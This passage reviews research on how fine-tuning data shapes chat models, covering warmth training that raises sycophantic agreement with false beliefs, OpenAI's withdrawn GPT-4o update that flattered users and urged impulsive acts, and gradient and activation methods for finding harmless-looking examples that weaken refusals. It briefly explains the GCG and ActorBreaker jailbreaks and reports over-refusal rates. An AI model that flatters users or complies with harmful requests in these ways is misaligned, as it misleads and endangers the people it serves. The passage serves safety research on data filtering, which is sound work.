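*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, July 2025) gives more direct evidence that SFT on conversations can make a model agree with users' mistakes. The researchers selected 1,617 ShareGPT conversations with 3,667 assistant replies and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping its facts unchanged. They then trained five existing chat models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

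The researchers compared each model before and after this training on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent. After training, error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

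The next test added a false belief to each question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and the gap was 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion. On plain questions, the gap in the same analysis was 6.8 points. About four of the 11 points therefore reflect extra agreement with the false belief, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy. When the user expressed sadness but no false belief, the gap widened to 11.9 points.

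Several controls support the conclusion that warmth caused these errors:

- **Cold replies.** The researchers stripped the warmth from the rewritten replies and trained two of the models on this version. Changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. Any facts lost in the warm rewriting would also have been missing from the cold version, so bad rewriting is an unlikely explanation.
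- **General ability.** Scores on exam questions and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the exam questions.
- **Refusals.** The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a general loss of safety training doesn't explain the errors.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter on average, at 734 characters compared with 877. After correcting for length, the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

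Prompting two of the original models to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently. Developers can introduce this problem through SFT without collecting any preferences. But the models had already gone through preference training, so the new data may have strengthened a link between warmth and agreement that they had learned earlier. Repeating the experiment on base models could test this.

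These results mean that developers choosing dialogue data need to consider the tone of replies as well as their factual accuracy. Training on two versions of the same conversations, with the same facts but a different tone, produced models with different error rates. Tests of a new mixture should include users who are upset and mistaken, since ordinary benchmarks missed most of the damage.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

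On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

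The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

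This account fits the evidence that people sometimes reward agreement, but OpenAI published no ablation, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points.

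OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The company has since said it will add such tests and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

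## Tracing an effect to particular training examples

Dataset ablations measure the combined effect of everything in a dataset. The Tülu 3 ablation, for example, doesn't show which of WildChat's 100,000 conversations to keep. Examples from a single dataset can have very different effects. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) trained copies of a chat model on two different sets of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The copies did about equally well on new problems, solving 21.0 and 19.2 percent, but one gave harmful answers to 53 percent of harmful requests and the other to 19 percent.

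Retraining a model once for every example would show exactly what each contributes, but this is impractical for a large mixture with close to a million examples. Data attribution methods estimate the contributions instead. Two common approaches compare examples by the changes they would make to the model or by the internal activity they produce in it.

### Comparing gradients

An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts). Each number is how fast the loss on that example rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other.

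Let g(z) be the gradient of a training example z and g(h) the gradient of an unwanted answer h. After one step of size η on z,

fall in the loss on h ≈ η · (g(z) · g(h))

The dot between the gradients is their inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products. A positive total means that training on z makes the unwanted answer more likely.

To find examples that weaken refusals, He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and paired each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. They averaged the gradients of the harmful answers to get g_harm and those of the refusals to get g_safe. They then gave every training example the score

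score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing. They also scaled the gradients to the same magnitude, because the raw scores had favored short answers.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (0.8, −0.6). The first numbers match because harmful and safe answers discuss the same subjects, while the second have opposite signs because the harmful answers comply and the safe ones refuse.

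| Training example | g(z) | g(z) · g_harm | g(z) · g_safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | (0, −1) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

With a step size of 0.1, training on A lowers the loss on harmful answers and on refusals by about 0.08 each, so it favors neither. Training on B lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.06 and raises the loss on refusals by the same amount. A ranking based only on similarity to harmful answers would wrongly put A first.

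He and colleagues saw this problem when they ranked the Dolly dataset without the refusal term. Training on the 100 highest-scoring examples produced harmful answers to 4.9 percent of requests, while training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples produced them for 47.9 percent. With the refusal term, the figures were 53.3 percent for the highest-scoring examples and 17.5 percent for the lowest, which is the order the ranking should give.

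The formula describes one small step from the starting model. Gradients change over thousands of steps, so the score is only a rough guide to what full training will do.

### A hundred harmless examples

He et al. tested their ranking on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no fully harmful answers to 520 harmful requests before further training. They first removed visibly harmful material and safety examples from Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows attack success rates after training, in percent, averaged over five seeds. The third row uses a method that needs less compute because it compares the model's internal representations of the examples instead of their gradients.

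| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Full dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8 percent, so the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage. The same examples also weakened other models, but by less. Gemma 7B's rate was 34.2 percent with random examples and about 49 percent with either selected set.

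Many of the selected examples were lists or calculations, so the researchers tested those formats directly. A random sample of 100 list examples from Alpaca produced a rate of 39.4 percent, and 100 mathematics examples produced 56.3 percent. When the researchers rewrote the answers in the random examples from the first row as lists, the rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 percent. This is strong evidence that format matters, because the requests stayed the same. One explanation they suggest is that a model trained to begin with "1." becomes less likely to begin with an apology.

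Accidental regularities like this may be common in mixtures assembled from many sources. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues traced several unexpected behaviors to patterns in Tülu 3's training data. If a feature of a request often accompanies a behavior in the data, the model can learn to respond to that feature instead of following the principle the developers intended.

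The experiment with 100 examples shows that training a model only on certain harmless data can weaken its refusals. It doesn't show that removing such data from a large mixture would make the model safer.

### Projecting activations onto a direction

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Activation projection measures how far these numbers point in a direction associated with a trait. Yang and colleagues used it to rank datasets by sycophancy, with the score

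s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **x** is a training example.
- **ā(x)** is the average of the activations at one chosen layer over the tokens of the assistant's replies. For ordinary text without an assistant, the average covers every token.
- **μ** is the average of ā(x) over a sample of all the training data, so a typical example scores zero.
- **v** is the direction for the trait, scaled to length 1.

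For example, with ā(x) = (2, 3), μ = (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Subtracting μ shifts every score by the same amount, so it makes the numbers easier to interpret without changing the ranking.

To find the direction v, the researchers used 450 prompts from the Perez opinion test, with the two positions labeled A and B. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the answer that disagreed with the user from those for the answer that agreed, then averaged the differences. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the prompts, which kept v from simply representing a letter.

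They then added multiples of v to the model's activations on 300 other prompts to check whether v affected the model's choices, and used the layer where adding it changed the answers most. Even with this check, they describe a high projection as suggestive evidence, not proof, that an example causes the trait.

One weakness of the score is that an example can express a trait the model already has, in which case training on it may change little. A second version therefore compares the training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would write itself:

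difference score = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here x is the request, and a is the activation for the request with the given answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score roughly approximates a gradient method. On 1,000 examples, simple projection took 57 seconds and the difference score took 142 seconds, mostly because the model had to generate its own answers. A full gradient method took 1,161 seconds, not counting a compute-intensive preparatory calculation.

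The methods that need less computation are less reliable when the training data is about a very different subject from the behavior. When Kowal and colleagues looked for flawed mathematics answers that made a model malicious in conversation, simple projection sometimes failed completely. Comparing representations also failed for He and colleagues on school mathematics, where the 100 examples ranked most dangerous produced a harmfulness rate of 18.3 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for the 100 ranked safest.

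### Screening real conversations

The difference score comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions linked to character traits such as malice or sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues report that the paper used these vectors to identify training data that would give a model a particular trait. They then applied the approach to OpenAssistant.

Training the Qwen2-7B base model on the English conversations raised its score on a multi-turn conversation test from 38 to 67. It also raised a judge's score for malicious answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then ranked the examples by their projection onto the "evil" direction and trained only on the 5 percent with the lowest projections. That model also scored 67 on the conversation test, but only 0.8 for malicious answers.

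These results suggest that a developer can keep the benefit of the dialogue data while avoiding most of the added malice. But the increase in malice was small, and the 5 percent version was the best of many that the researchers tried. Malice also rose with the amount of data, so some of the improvement could come from training on fewer conversations. A comparison with a random 5 percent would separate that effect from the effect of choosing particular conversations.

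Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, used projection to look for ordinary examples that weaken refusals. They found that after training on harmless data, chat models could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests but were more likely to comply with both. They therefore built a direction from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and ranked examples by how far they would shift a model towards compliance. To save time, they used the activation at the end of the request in place of the model's own answer.

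They removed the top-ranked 20 percent of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained on the rest. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on one of their three tests.

| Model | Before training | All examples | 20% removed by He's gradient method | 20% removed by DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 26.8 |

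The comparison does not include removing a random 20 percent of the data. The gradient method is a partial substitute, because it removed the same number of examples and had a much smaller effect on two of the models. The drops with DataShield are therefore unlikely to come only from having less data. But two of the three models trained on filtered data were still much less safe than before training.

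### SafeTulu

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradient similarity to score all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. They removed the 20 percent most aligned with unsafe answers and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

Storing a full gradient for every example would take far too much space, so they reduced the cost in three ways. They used a small model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They then compressed the gradient of each layer into two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity between a training example and an unsafe answer is

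similarity = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′), summed over layers

where u′ and v′ belong to the unsafe answer. Scoring the mixture in this way took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

The unsafe answers were 43,469 responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The researchers sorted them into clusters and compared each training example with the cluster it matched best. This method uses the complete text, whereas He's method uses ten tokens and subtracts similarity to refusals.

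The study trained three small models and one larger one on SafeTulu and on four alternatives, using three seeds each. The alternatives were the full mixture and three versions of it with 20 percent of the data removed. The removed data was chosen at random in one version, by an LLM judge's ratings of how unsafe each text was in another, and by He's method in the third.

The models were tested with two attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly adjusts the string to make the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker holds a conversation that starts with innocent questions about people or organizations related to the harmful goal and gradually moves towards that goal. In the table, "ability" is the plain average of six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, coding and medicine. All figures are percentages, and lower is better except for ability.

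| Model | Measure | Full mixture | Random removal | LLM judge | He's method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | GCG | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | ActorBreaker | 43.0 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Ability | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Over-refusal | 65.3 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GCG | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
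| Llama 3.2 1B | ActorBreaker | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ability | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Over-refusal | 70.9 | 61.6 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | GCG | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | ActorBreaker | 47.0 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Ability | 22.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Over-refusal | 49.5 | 47.7 | 57.3 | 47.6 | 51.1 |
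| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ActorBreaker | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ability | 50.9 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal | 68.6 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 66.5 |

Both attacks succeeded least often with SafeTulu in all four models. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is a relative fall. For Qwen, GCG's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7 percent, a relative fall of 22 percent. The relative falls for the small Llama and OLMo models were 20 and 14 percent. The larger Llama model had a relative fall of 40 percent, but its rate was already low and fell by only 4.7 points.

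The results for ActorBreaker are less certain. Compared with random removal, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 2.7 to 6.0 points, and each difference is only about twice its standard error. All four differences are reductions, though, so chance is a less likely explanation. The researchers also planned the conversations with a weaker model than ActorBreaker's creators used, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

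The models lost very little ability. None of the six scores fell more than one point below the full-mixture score in any model. Qwen's average rose by 4.8 points, but it also rose by 3.5 when examples were removed at random, so most of the gain didn't depend on which examples were removed. Qwen's full-mixture scores also varied widely between seeds. Over-refusal didn't change consistently.

The size of SafeTulu's lead over the LLM judge depends partly on the choice to remove 20 percent of the data. For Llama 3.2 1B, gradient filtering lowered GCG's success rate steadily as the researchers removed up to 20 percent, but the rate rose back to 39.0 at 40 percent. The judge did best at 10 percent, with a rate of 35.0. If each method uses its best amount, SafeTulu's lead shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.7.

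### What the filter removed

The filter removed 18.7 percent of WildChat, close to its overall rate, and 35.8 percent of a group of datasets containing OpenAssistant and some very small ones. It removed only 7.9 percent of NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems. Dropping all the conversations would therefore have discarded many examples that the filter classified as safe.

Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common in the examples the filter removed than in those it kept from the same dataset. In NuminaMath, these included failed attempts to run Python code. In other datasets, the filter favored simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic problems told as stories. In WildChat, it removed English conversations more often than those in other languages. In one removed exchange, a user says "hi" and the assistant offers to help.

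The researchers think direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". SafeTulu's removed examples were clearly shorter in six of eleven major datasets, but Zhang and colleagues found that the examples most likely to weaken refusals tended to be longer answers to open-ended questions. Either the causes vary between datasets or each method picks out different features.

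The filter also removed about 40 percent of each of the two large safety datasets in the mixture. One removed example is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. Such examples may resemble unsafe answers partly because they share a subject, as with example A in the two-parameter model. Filtering out more data could then remove too many refusals, which may be why the model became less safe at 40 percent removal, but the experiment didn't test this.

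Gradient scores can also depend heavily on the model that calculates them. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues used two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They measured how often an insecure example had a gradient more similar to the models' harmful answers than a secure example did. Chance was 50 percent, and the results were 86.5 percent for Mistral and 60.4 percent for Qwen. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's harmful answers, the result fell to 24.7 percent, which means the ranking was mostly backwards. SafeTulu's scores came from a small Qwen model and still helped Llama and OLMo, but a developer can't assume that scores will always transfer well.

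### Testing a lead against random removal

A high score identifies an example worth investigating. To test whether the high-scoring examples cause a behavior, a developer has to remove them, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number at random. The effect of choosing those particular examples is

effect of selection = rate after random removal − rate after selected removal

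For Qwen and GCG, the difference is 52.0 − 37.0 = 15.0 points. Comparing SafeTulu with only the full mixture would not separate this effect from any effect of having less data.

A method can identify harmful examples without being a useful filter. He et al. found 100 examples that made a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests when it was trained on them alone. But when Reddy et al. used the same method to remove 20 percent of Tülu 3, the GCG jailbreak attack succeeded against OLMo 49.0 percent of the time, compared with 48.0 percent after random removal. In a large mixture, the remaining examples may teach the same habits.

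In the post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a version of Olmo 3 on its SFT data and tried to remove various behaviors by filtering the data with LLM judges, projections and gradients. For most behaviors, none of the methods beat removing data at random. One target was the sentence "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 percent of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet filtering out 10 percent of the data didn't make the model say the sentence less.

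The methods did work when the researchers deliberately mixed misaligned examples into harmless data. This suggests that filtering works best when a distinct group of examples causes the behavior. Many ordinary assistant habits don't seem to come from such a group, since the researchers could reproduce most of them by training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems. Refusal was the main exception, which fits with SafeTulu's success.

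Results on other conversation data vary. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model predict which faults 1,000 UltraChat examples would cause and remove the examples responsible. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data caused less misalignment than the full data in all four models they trained. The results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random, and the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clearer success with preference data. OLMo 2 7B had started complying with some harmful requests during DPO, and removing the examples flagged by the method before retraining significantly reduced this behavior.

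The random control should resemble the selected removal as closely as possible. SafeTulu removed a much larger share of some datasets than of others, so its advantage over random removal could come partly from changing the balance of the mixture. A developer could check this by randomly removing as many examples from each dataset as SafeTulu did. For conversations, it also makes sense to match the number of turns and the length of the replies.

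A pattern in the removed data needs a separate test to show whether it caused the effect. He's team tested lists by changing the format of otherwise identical examples. For SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues suggest removing only the NuminaMath examples with Python errors and measuring whether attacks succeed less often. A developer who suspects that brief, compliant replies in a chat log weaken refusals could have a model lengthen those replies, keep the users' messages unchanged, and retrain once on each version.
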